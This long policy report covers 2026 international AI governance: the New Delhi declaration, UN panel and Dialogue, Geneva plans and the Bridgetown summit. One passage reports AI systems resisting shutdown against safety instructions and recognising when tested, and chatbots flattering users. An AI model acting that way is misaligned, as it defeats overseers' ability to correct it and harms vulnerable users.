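- **Science:** a network of research institutions that would pool their AI capabilities.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging experience of AI in areas such as education, health and farming.
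- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a handbook on developing an AI workforce.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for AI systems that use less energy, and a handbook on infrastructure.

The declaration connects safety with development mainly through the Trusted AI Commons. A new regulator in a country without its own specialists could take a ready-made test from the commons and adapt it to local languages and laws. But the declaration does not provide a budget, staff or a host institution for the commons, and a regulator with nobody to run a benchmark would get little use from it.

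The declaration's drafters avoided any suggestion of obligation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under a thousand words. The governments only "take note" of most of the shared resources, a diplomatic phrase that commits them to neither approval nor support. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, and the security pillar mentions only "potential security aspects". The declaration does not refer to the second *International AI Safety Report*, although it had come out earlier that month with a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for the summit.

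### Two commitments from AI companies

India also persuaded companies to sign the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Its list includes no Chinese companies, although one, Zhipu, had signed the earlier commitments at Seoul.

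In one of the two commitments, companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains that governments could use the data to make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry could learn, for example, whether accountants in its country were using chatbots to check their work or to do all of it. Only the companies have this information, so the commitment could be valuable even without any new aid. But the companies decide what to count and how much detail to release, and a ministry cannot check their figures against the original records.

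The other commitment is to strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings, where safeguards designed in English often fail. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes this as extending safety testing to multilingual capabilities, but notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the commitment, since better testing in Hindi, for example, can help them reach new customers as well as detect dangerous answers.

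Fortune (2026) presents the two New Delhi pledges as "safety commitments", but only the one on evaluation has much to do with safety in the sense used at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Neither requires a company to withhold a dangerous model. Compared with Seoul, the companies promised less about severe harm and more about people who had been missing from their tests and data.

### Investment pledges

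The largest sums announced in New Delhi were investment pledges that had little to do with the declaration. Fortune put the boost to investment at $200 billion, while Vaishnaw spoke of more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone. Two Indian conglomerates pledged most of the money. Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035 for renewable-powered data centres. Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to the Global South.

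These are corporate plans for several years ahead, so actual spending may be much lower. The two Indian pledges are also for business in India and do not directly benefit other countries that endorsed the declaration, such as Mozambique. The declaration did not attach any safety conditions to the pledges. During the summit, India separately gained access to American technology partnerships by joining Pax Silica, a US-led group on the AI supply chain.

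### Whether wide endorsement was worth the vague text

The number of endorsers kept growing after the summit. At the close, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few days later, the count was 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The foreign ministry now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. A draft circulated before the summit, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), had a blank for the number of countries, and the published version omits the number.

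The declaration's endorsers span a remarkable political range, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Cuba. But many of the countries that the summit particularly hoped to serve are missing. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa did not, though both had signed in Paris.

Critics argue that India won such broad support by keeping the declaration vague, and a comparison with the Paris statement supports them. The Paris statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI in its title and referred to human rights and the United Nations in its text. None of these terms appears in the New Delhi declaration. The United States could endorse the declaration without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Britain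 had complained that the Paris statement was unclear on governance and included too little on national security. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the same complaints apply to it at least as well.

The declaration's vagueness also weakened its provisions on development, though critics mention this less often. It has seven pillars but does not promise any country a sum of money, a quantity of compute or a date by which help will arrive. It drops the language on risk without offering firmer promises on access in return.

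Defenders reply that an agreement without the main AI powers would achieve very little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the news agency AFP that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all, and urged governments to build on them with binding ones. NDTV describes the voluntary approach as a way to reconcile the priorities of advanced AI economies with those of developing countries that want access to the technology. China had not signed in Seoul and the United States had not signed in Paris, so New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley Park at which both endorsed the main text.

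That reply has some merit, because shared tests and evidence are more useful when the countries that build the models take part. But both powers had also signed the Bletchley Park declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so a long list of members did not by itself require governments to drop the subject of risk. The main change was in American policy after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and India adjusted the New Delhi declaration to suit it. The loss would be worth accepting if the new members used the shared resources or later agreed on something firmer, but the New Delhi declaration gives them no timetable for doing so.

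### Switzerland's plans for 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss communications office's page *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, 2026). This would return safety to the official agenda alongside development. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme and recruit participants. Preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

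The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs. It will accept sponsors, but the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) rules out letting them influence the agenda or the political results. The budget is for a meeting, so any programme that results will need other funders.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has been cautious about rules. In July 2026 he said that international governance of AI was positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In September he said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*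 (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he has also said Switzerland will emphasise the participation of developing countries.

Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues in the Swiss parliament proposed that Switzerland use the summit to start work on an ambitious, legally binding agreement to control severe risks from very capable AI. The government opposed the motion in November, though it shared some of the sponsors' concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, explains in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the government does support a separate motion, from members of every parliamentary group, for greater ambition and the necessary funds. Andrey wants the summit to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. He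 suggests that the Swiss institute that tests products for cybersecurity could also test AI, and that an open Swiss language model and a public supercomputer could contribute to a shared research centre modelled on CERN.

Such a centre could serve both policy aims, since scientists from poorer countries could use the computer and help to test models there. It would need a budget and members willing to pay for it, and a summit declaration can supply neither. Civil society groups have also raised the problem of follow-up. The organisers of a workshop held to prepare for Geneva asked participants from five regions how to fund wider participation and what would hold governments to their commitments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host, so Switzerland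 will have only a year to act on the answers before it hands over the agenda.

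## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

A summit host can drop what the previous host started, as France did with the shared risk thresholds that ministers had asked for in Seoul. Governments have set up a more lasting process at the United Nations, with a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of member states called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports every year on AI's benefits and risks, and the member states discuss them at the Dialogue. The General Assembly gave both a mandate that covers safety and development. Neither can make rules, inspect companies or pay for projects, so the UN process has far less power than the IAEA.

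### Two resolutions and one mandate

In 2024 the General Assembly passed its first two resolutions devoted to AI, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China, the two leading AI powers. The American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, passed in March with more than 120 co-sponsors. It called on governments to encourage testing of AI systems before and after release, to develop safeguards that work across borders, and to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The Chinese resolution, which passed in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, dealt with capacity-building. It called for more help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and research, and for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, most likely a criticism of American controls on chip exports.

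The two texts differed mainly in emphasis, and both left out military uses. The American one, whose title ends with "for sustainable development", also asked for help in closing digital divides, and the Chinese one also endorsed safe and trustworthy AI. Each government supported the other's resolution, and the assembly adopted both by consensus. Such resolutions are recommendations, so they did not oblige anyone to test a model or pay for a data centre.

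The idea of a single process came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* recounts that the body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Governments accepted both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted in September 2024. Paragraph 50 of the compact calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI, a passage that the digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026) quoted in a letter to the Dialogue's organisers. The compact also called for ways to finance capacity-building, which led to the proposal for a Global Fund.

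In August 2025 the General Assembly created both bodies through resolution 79/325. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue: safe AI, capacity gaps, AI's wider social and economic effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source AI. Its statement of purpose, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes, is narrower and says the discussions should help AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other matters) and to close digital divides. Because the stated purpose is development, a delegation that wants to talk mainly about access can cite the resolution in support, even though safety is the first subject listed.

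### How the panel and the Dialogue work

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a June notice from the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General proposed the list and the General Assembly approved it. Members serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, eight of them African. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

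The panel reviews existing research on the civilian uses of AI and publishes an assessment each year, with shorter briefs in between, including one on capacity-building. It does not test models itself and has no right to see a company's records. Its work may inform policy, but it may not recommend specific policies. These limits protect its independence but make it rely on what companies and academics choose to publish.

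The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York. The panel presents its findings, ministers and ambassadors make statements, and companies, researchers and civil society groups join the thematic sessions. Two Co-Chairs, ambassadors appointed by the president of the General Assembly, then write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate this text, which reduces its political weight. But no delegation can veto a sentence, so the Co-Chairs can record disagreements that a joint declaration would leave out.

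Four UN bodies share the secretariat: the Secretary-General's office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The ITU has long worked on connecting poorer countries, and UNESCO wrote a widely adopted recommendation on the ethics of AI. None of the four tests frontier models, so the secretariat has to rely on other organizations for technical safety work.

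The events held alongside the Dialogue also lean towards development. In 2026 the Dialogue took place in the same week as a UN forum on the information society and AI for Good, a yearly ITU summit that has promoted uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals since 2017. In 2027 it will take place next to a UN forum on science and technology for the same goals. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies practical advantages in sharing a site with AI for Good, because the Dialogue gets an established audience from industry and needs fewer resources of its own. But it calls for safeguards against undue corporate influence, since AI for Good is partly a showcase for companies' products.

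Funding is the weakest part of the design. The panel relies partly on donors, and the Dialogue has no fund to pay for training, compute or tests. In a submission to the organisers, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, asked the Dialogue to create dedicated funding for capacity-building (CCG and GNI, 2026). They also wanted concrete commitments from governments and companies, with a way to hold them to account.

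### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations says delegations from 163 countries attended, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By any of these counts, attendance was far wider than at the AI summits. If Guterres is right that 111 of the countries were new to international talks on AI, newcomers made up about two-thirds of the delegations.

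The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes:

- **AI opportunities and implications** covered the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI.
- **Bridging AI divides** covered capacity-building, access to applications, high-performance computing and open-source AI.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI** also covered ways to make different countries' rules compatible.
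- **Human rights** also covered transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The grouping gave each aim its own session, which made the programme easy to follow but let a delegation send its development officials to one session and its safety experts to another.

Tammsaar hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online, a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The results were much more modest. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compares the delegations' statements and finds little common ground on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The main group of developing countries, speaking with China, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules but said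 very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace and security.

The scholars found one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. It paired universal access to AI with governments' ability to set conditions on that access. This combines the two aims usefully because it treats regulation as something a country needs in order to adopt AI on its own terms. For instance, a health ministry with its own testers can refuse a diagnostic system that fails on local patients and still buy a better one.

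The Co-Chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four "areas of emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The second is that gaps in infrastructure, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential. The third is respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and above all the protection of children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

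Safety took up a quarter of the programme, but the four areas of convergence do not include testing before release, incident reporting or the loss of control over advanced systems. Among harms, countries agreed most clearly on harm to children, perhaps because it is already visible everywhere and no government wants to defend it. On development, the Co-Chairs described what was missing in some detail, but they gave no amount or donor for "sustained investment". They also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

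Costa Rica made the most practical proposal for joining the two aims, which it called "minimum viable interoperability" and wanted in place by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on five basics: common terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing AI in several languages. For example, if regulators in Kenya and Peru found the same fault in an imported medical AI system but described it in incompatible ways, neither would notice the pattern. With a shared form, the second country could learn of the fault from the first country's report. Chatham House adds that this would also help development, because a small company in a poorer country could show that it complies with several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each.

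One speaker in the safety session said such a scheme would have to allow for unequal resources. According to the United Nations transcript, 5G networks covered 70% of the population in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa, which attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. Rules that assume every country has advanced networks and specialist regulators would reproduce that inequality. But the speaker said national circumstances do not justify systems that cannot compare evidence or recognise one another's safeguards, and proposed that countries phase in the common basics as their institutions become able to apply them.

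Smaller groups of countries could start this work without waiting for all 193 UN members. Chatham House describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect such groups through an online Partnerships Hub. Some groups would pool compute, and others would write common standards for problems such as detecting deepfakes. But the hub cannot bind the United States or China, and Chatham House warns that a poorly managed network of coalitions could fragment AI governance further.

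### The consultation before the meeting

The organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Priorities seemed clearly split, with only governments putting capacity-building first and most other groups putting safety first, as Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports.

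The split means less than it seems to, because respondents could choose up to four subjects. They were asked on the consultation form which of the seven subjects from resolution 79/325 "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Nobody had to rank safety against capacity-building. The organisers probably ranked the subjects by how often each group chose them. If 80 out of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, capacity-building would come first, even though at least 58 governments had chosen both.

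The form's question was also about what each organisation wanted to work on, rather than what it thought most important for the world. A ministry without engineers has an obvious reason to ask the UN for training, and a research group that studies AI accidents has an obvious reason to choose safety. Capacity-building also includes the ability to govern AI, so a government that ticked it may have wanted money for a regulator.

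The respondents also weren't a representative sample. They volunteered, and a small charity's form counted as much as a large one's. Even if every UN member had sent one submission, governments would have made up only about 13% of the total. The ranking is reasonable evidence that governments want practical help from the UN more often than other groups do, but not that they would give up safety to get it.

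### How the panel weighs benefits and risks

The panel released its first assessment on 1 July, only a few months after its members took office, and called it preliminary. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a balanced analysis, meaning one that judges the data without a bias towards optimism or pessimism. It does not weigh the total benefits against the total harms to reach an overall verdict. It concludes that AI can do a great deal for health, education and science if countries also invest in the skills and institutions to use it well, and that rapid, unchecked deployment brings considerable risks.

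The strongest evidence of benefit comes from specific tasks. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. Radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Laboratories in which AI agents plan and run chemistry experiments have found new materials more than ten times as fast. In some research settings, AI may have cut the work of screening scientific papers by about 60%.

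The panel lists harms that have already happened. AI-generated child sexual abuse images and deepfakes are circulating more often, chatbots that flatter their users have been linked to severe mental health crises and some deaths, and criminals use AI in cyberattacks. The panel also describes dangers that could become much larger. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The panel finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

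These kinds of evidence can't be measured on one scale. A researcher can measure how much faster a laboratory works, but no one can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe. A laboratory test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it will be. The panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time they have it. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), and urged governments not to wait.

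For a health ministry, the balance of benefits and risks depends less on the model than on how people use it. The panel compares two uses of general-purpose AI in medicine. Clinicians save time on paperwork by using it to organise information they already have and can check. But about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health, and patients also rely on the same systems for possible diagnoses, where a mistake can be serious and nobody may be monitoring the answers. Instead of making a single decision for or against AI in health, a country could therefore encourage the first use immediately while restricting or testing the second.

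The panel also shows that the benefits and risks of AI are unevenly distributed. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. The panel argues that access to a chatbot does little to correct this imbalance without local skills and institutions. This is the report's strongest support for planning safety and development together, although the panel's mandate does not allow it to say how much a government should spend on either.

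A yearly report may also be too slow. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the faster rate, the tasks would become eight times as long in a year. The thematic briefs could help cover developments between reports. The next annual report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as the first comprehensive one, will come out in time for the 2027 Dialogue.

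### Scientists and diplomats on separate tracks

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safety in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they complain that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to one another. They want independent tests of new systems before release, against agreed thresholds, and public reporting of incidents. But they consider three smaller steps possible immediately:

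- **A formal channel for evidence:** the panel's findings would go directly into the preparations for the next Dialogue.
- **A common reference baseline for safety:** the UN would assemble it from existing texts, such as the Seoul company commitments, the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), UNESCO's recommendation and the technical standards that engineers already use.
- **Money and trials for wider participation:** a trust fund would pay for poorer countries, researchers and civil society to attend. A few countries would also run joint "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under the supervision of several regulators.

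The complaint needs some qualification, since the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. But the presentation is one-way and takes place on the opening day, so diplomats cannot easily ask the panel what a proposed incident form would miss or whether a small regulator could run a certain test. The scientists, in turn, may not learn which questions the negotiators are stuck on.

A closer link could also let governments weaken the AI panel's findings. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora model their trust fund on the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the text political authority, but also gives each government a chance to soften findings it dislikes. The AI panel would do better to take questions from diplomats and keep sole control over the answers.

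Of the three proposals, the baseline would probably most help a country starting from nothing. A new regulator could see which safeguards other countries already expect and choose those it can afford, without comparing half a dozen documents. The baseline would still be voluntary, and the Seoul commitments address companies that build frontier models, which most countries do not have. The trust fund matters for safety as well as fairness, because without it the officials who know how a system fails in Amharic or Quechua may not be able to help write the common tests.

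### American opposition

The United States led the safety resolution of 2024 but has since turned against UN involvement in AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and he repeated this position at the New Delhi summit. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

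The panel can't dictate anything. It reviews published research and cannot even recommend a policy, so this objection is hard to accept as a description of the panel. It makes more sense as a worry about later steps. A shared assessment can lead to shared expectations, and governments may then write those expectations into national laws that bind American companies abroad, as supporters of the UN process hope they will.

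No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not stop the panel. Two American scientists serve on it, but the panel and the Dialogue lose a lot without the American government's cooperation. Most frontier developers are American, and much of the evidence on their models is confidential. The American government could encourage them to share it, while the UN can only ask. The United States also has other places to discuss AI safety. At the G7 summit that France hosted in 2026, leaders of the main rich democracies discussed incident sharing, supply-chain security and the protection of children, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to take part, but most developing countries have no place at the G7.

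China supports a central role for the UN, which suits it because it criticises American export controls and has many allies in the Global South. It has also founded a separate organisation for AI cooperation, so it does not depend on the UN process.

### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Swiss summit. Its Co-Chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

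Governments could ignore the Geneva summary because it was the Co-Chairs' own text. They will have to agree on this one, so it will carry more weight, but any reluctant country will be able to weaken it. The basic difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The New Delhi declaration shows how much content governments may remove to keep every country's support.

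CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a joint report in which civil society groups urged the Co-Chairs to write "red lines" into the Geneva summary, including bans on mass biometric surveillance, on AI that uses lethal force, and on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Such bans would have little chance in the text that governments must now agree on, and lethal force is largely a military question outside the process. Governments are more likely to agree on Costa Rica's five basics, because these are technical and would not require the United States or China to change its policy. Poorer countries could also use them, provided that someone pays for the staff to do so.

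The process will also lose Guterres, who called for a global framework on AI risks in November, when he leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less attention and fewer staff. Chatham House recommends making the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies responsible for continuing the work between meetings.

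## The Bridgetown summit and the proposed fund for AI capacity

At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres listed safety, capacity, human rights and transparency as separate priorities for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). On 23 November he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown that treated capacity as part of safety. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, Mottley argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems.

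Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). These teams investigate cyberattacks, warn other possible victims and help restore systems. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. If criminals use a new model to attack banks, a country without a team may have nobody to receive or act on a warning from abroad.

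More than 250 people from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

### The Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The call is not binding, and the organisers did not plan a negotiated text. But it made investment in poorer countries a central request of the safety summit itself. At Bletchley Park, governments had only welcomed capacity-building in the declaration, and Britain had announced its aid programme separately.

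Participants also wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, shared regional pools of AI chips, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by the summit. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

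Barbados has no frontier developer to control, so it gives up little by supporting that initiative, and its support adds political weight. Finland and Norway can help pay for AI capacity. Countries most worried about frontier models could usefully exchange support with those most worried about being left out, but so far neither side has made its support conditional on the other's.

### The risk framework Guterres wants

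At the end of the summit, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. They did not adopt one in Bridgetown. allAfrica lists six elements that he wants it to include:

- safety precautions that all countries would have in common;
- similar methods for testing AI systems;
- well-defined standards and safeguards;
- minimum rules on transparency;
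- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies;
- help for every country in applying the rest.

Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another's failures. Near misses reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. If a hospital in Ghana catches and reports an AI system recommending ten times the correct dose, a hospital in Jamaica with the same system could check for the error that day.

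The final element brings development into the framework. A country that could not meet a testing standard would have grounds to ask for help, instead of failing to comply. But Guterres has not said who would have to provide that help.

Gill said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The United States' standards agency published a voluntary guide of this kind, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. An international version could save a new regulator years of work by providing common terms and procedures.

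A voluntary framework seems less suited to providing independent oversight of frontier models. An inspector without legal powers can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer can withdraw access after an embarrassing finding. Governments would therefore need to require access through national laws or persuade companies to grant it in contracts.

In *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), published in The Express Tribune, the news agency AFP calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It also reports that American technology executives agreed to a voluntary safety code in September. The rivalry is a serious objection to the plan for oversight because most frontier developers are in those two countries. It matters much less for common tests and incident reports because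 other countries could start using them among themselves.

The one-year deadline falls after both the New York Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact that September, so governments can work on a text at both. Guterres will have left office by then. He said he would advise his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen, that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world.

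### Routes to AI capacity without a frontier model

The day before the summit, the UN scientific panel published a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises three routes:

- **Use an existing system.** A ministry can subscribe to a foreign chatbot or buy software that contains a model. This is the quickest route, but the supplier controls the model and can change or withdraw it.
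- **Run or adapt an openly available model.** Local engineers can download an open-weight model, train it further on local data and keep sensitive records in the country. They also take over much of the responsibility for its safety.
- **Build a new system.** This need not be a frontier model. A country might build a small model that recognises diseases in photographs of cassava leaves.

The panel recommends starting from the problem, the available resources and national priorities, and then choosing the technology. A health ministry that wants to detect tuberculosis in X-rays, for example, may need a narrow image model and more radiographers rather than a general chatbot. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, task-specific systems already have documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel considers the wider productivity gains from frontier models still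 uncertain.

The panel also argues that countries can avoid many of AI's risks by developing narrower systems or adapting open-weight models, while they prepare to share widely in the benefits. The argument is convincing for risks from a country's own use of AI. A model that diagnoses cassava disease cannot write a computer virus or persuade a lonely teenager to trust it. It can still misdiagnose a crop, but agronomists can measure its error rate and farmers can ignore its advice.

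Adapting a large open-weight model reduces dependence on a supplier but avoids fewer risks, because the model may keep its dangerous capabilities and further training can weaken its safeguards. Neither route protects a country from other people's use of frontier models. A bank in Barbados that has never bought AI is still exposed to a criminal abroad who uses a frontier model to find flaws in the bank's software.

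The panel partly allows for this by also calling for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment. But a country without a frontier developer cannot impose most of those guardrails itself. National capacity therefore reduces a country's risks but does not replace safety policy in the countries where companies build the models.

Poorer countries can do more of the work on language themselves. Safeguards are often weaker in languages with little training data, as the panel had reported in July, and the brief describes a way to find the gaps. Native speakers can write test questions in their own language, including requests that a model should refuse, and check the answers. A health ministry can use the same questions to find out whether a chatbot gives useful advice, and a regulator can use them to find out whether it gives dangerous advice.

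### Shared chips and scarce data

The proposed regional pools would consist of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Governments, companies and philanthropies would jointly give countries access to a basic level of computing power. Sharing makes sense because a small country needs computing power in bursts. It might need many chips for two weeks to adapt a language model and very few for the next three months, when other countries could use the pooled chips.

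A single project may cost less than talk of a compute gap suggests. Suppose a university needs 64 GPUs for two weeks to adapt an open model to Haitian Creole. That is about 21,500 GPU-hours, or roughly $65,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Preparing the data could easily cost more, since people must collect recordings, correct transcripts and get permission to use them.

The panel's brief supports this order of priorities. The panel found that data and the rules for managing it had the highest reuse value but attracted the least investment. It also found that countries could adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. A Creole dataset can serve a health chatbot, a school tutor and a safety test for many years, whereas chips become outdated.

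A regional pool could still be worth having. Rental companies may raise prices, demand payment in dollars or lose permission to export their services, and some governments do not want medical records to leave the region. A Caribbean site would need to be chosen carefully because electricity is expensive on many islands and hurricanes can damage power lines and data centres. The pool's managers would also have to check who was using it and for what, since engineers can use the same chips to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. They could reserve some hours for safety tests so that a regulator could examine a model without buying hardware.

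### The proposed Global Fund

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for this kind of work. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, and governments addressed financing in the Global Digital Compact. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue.

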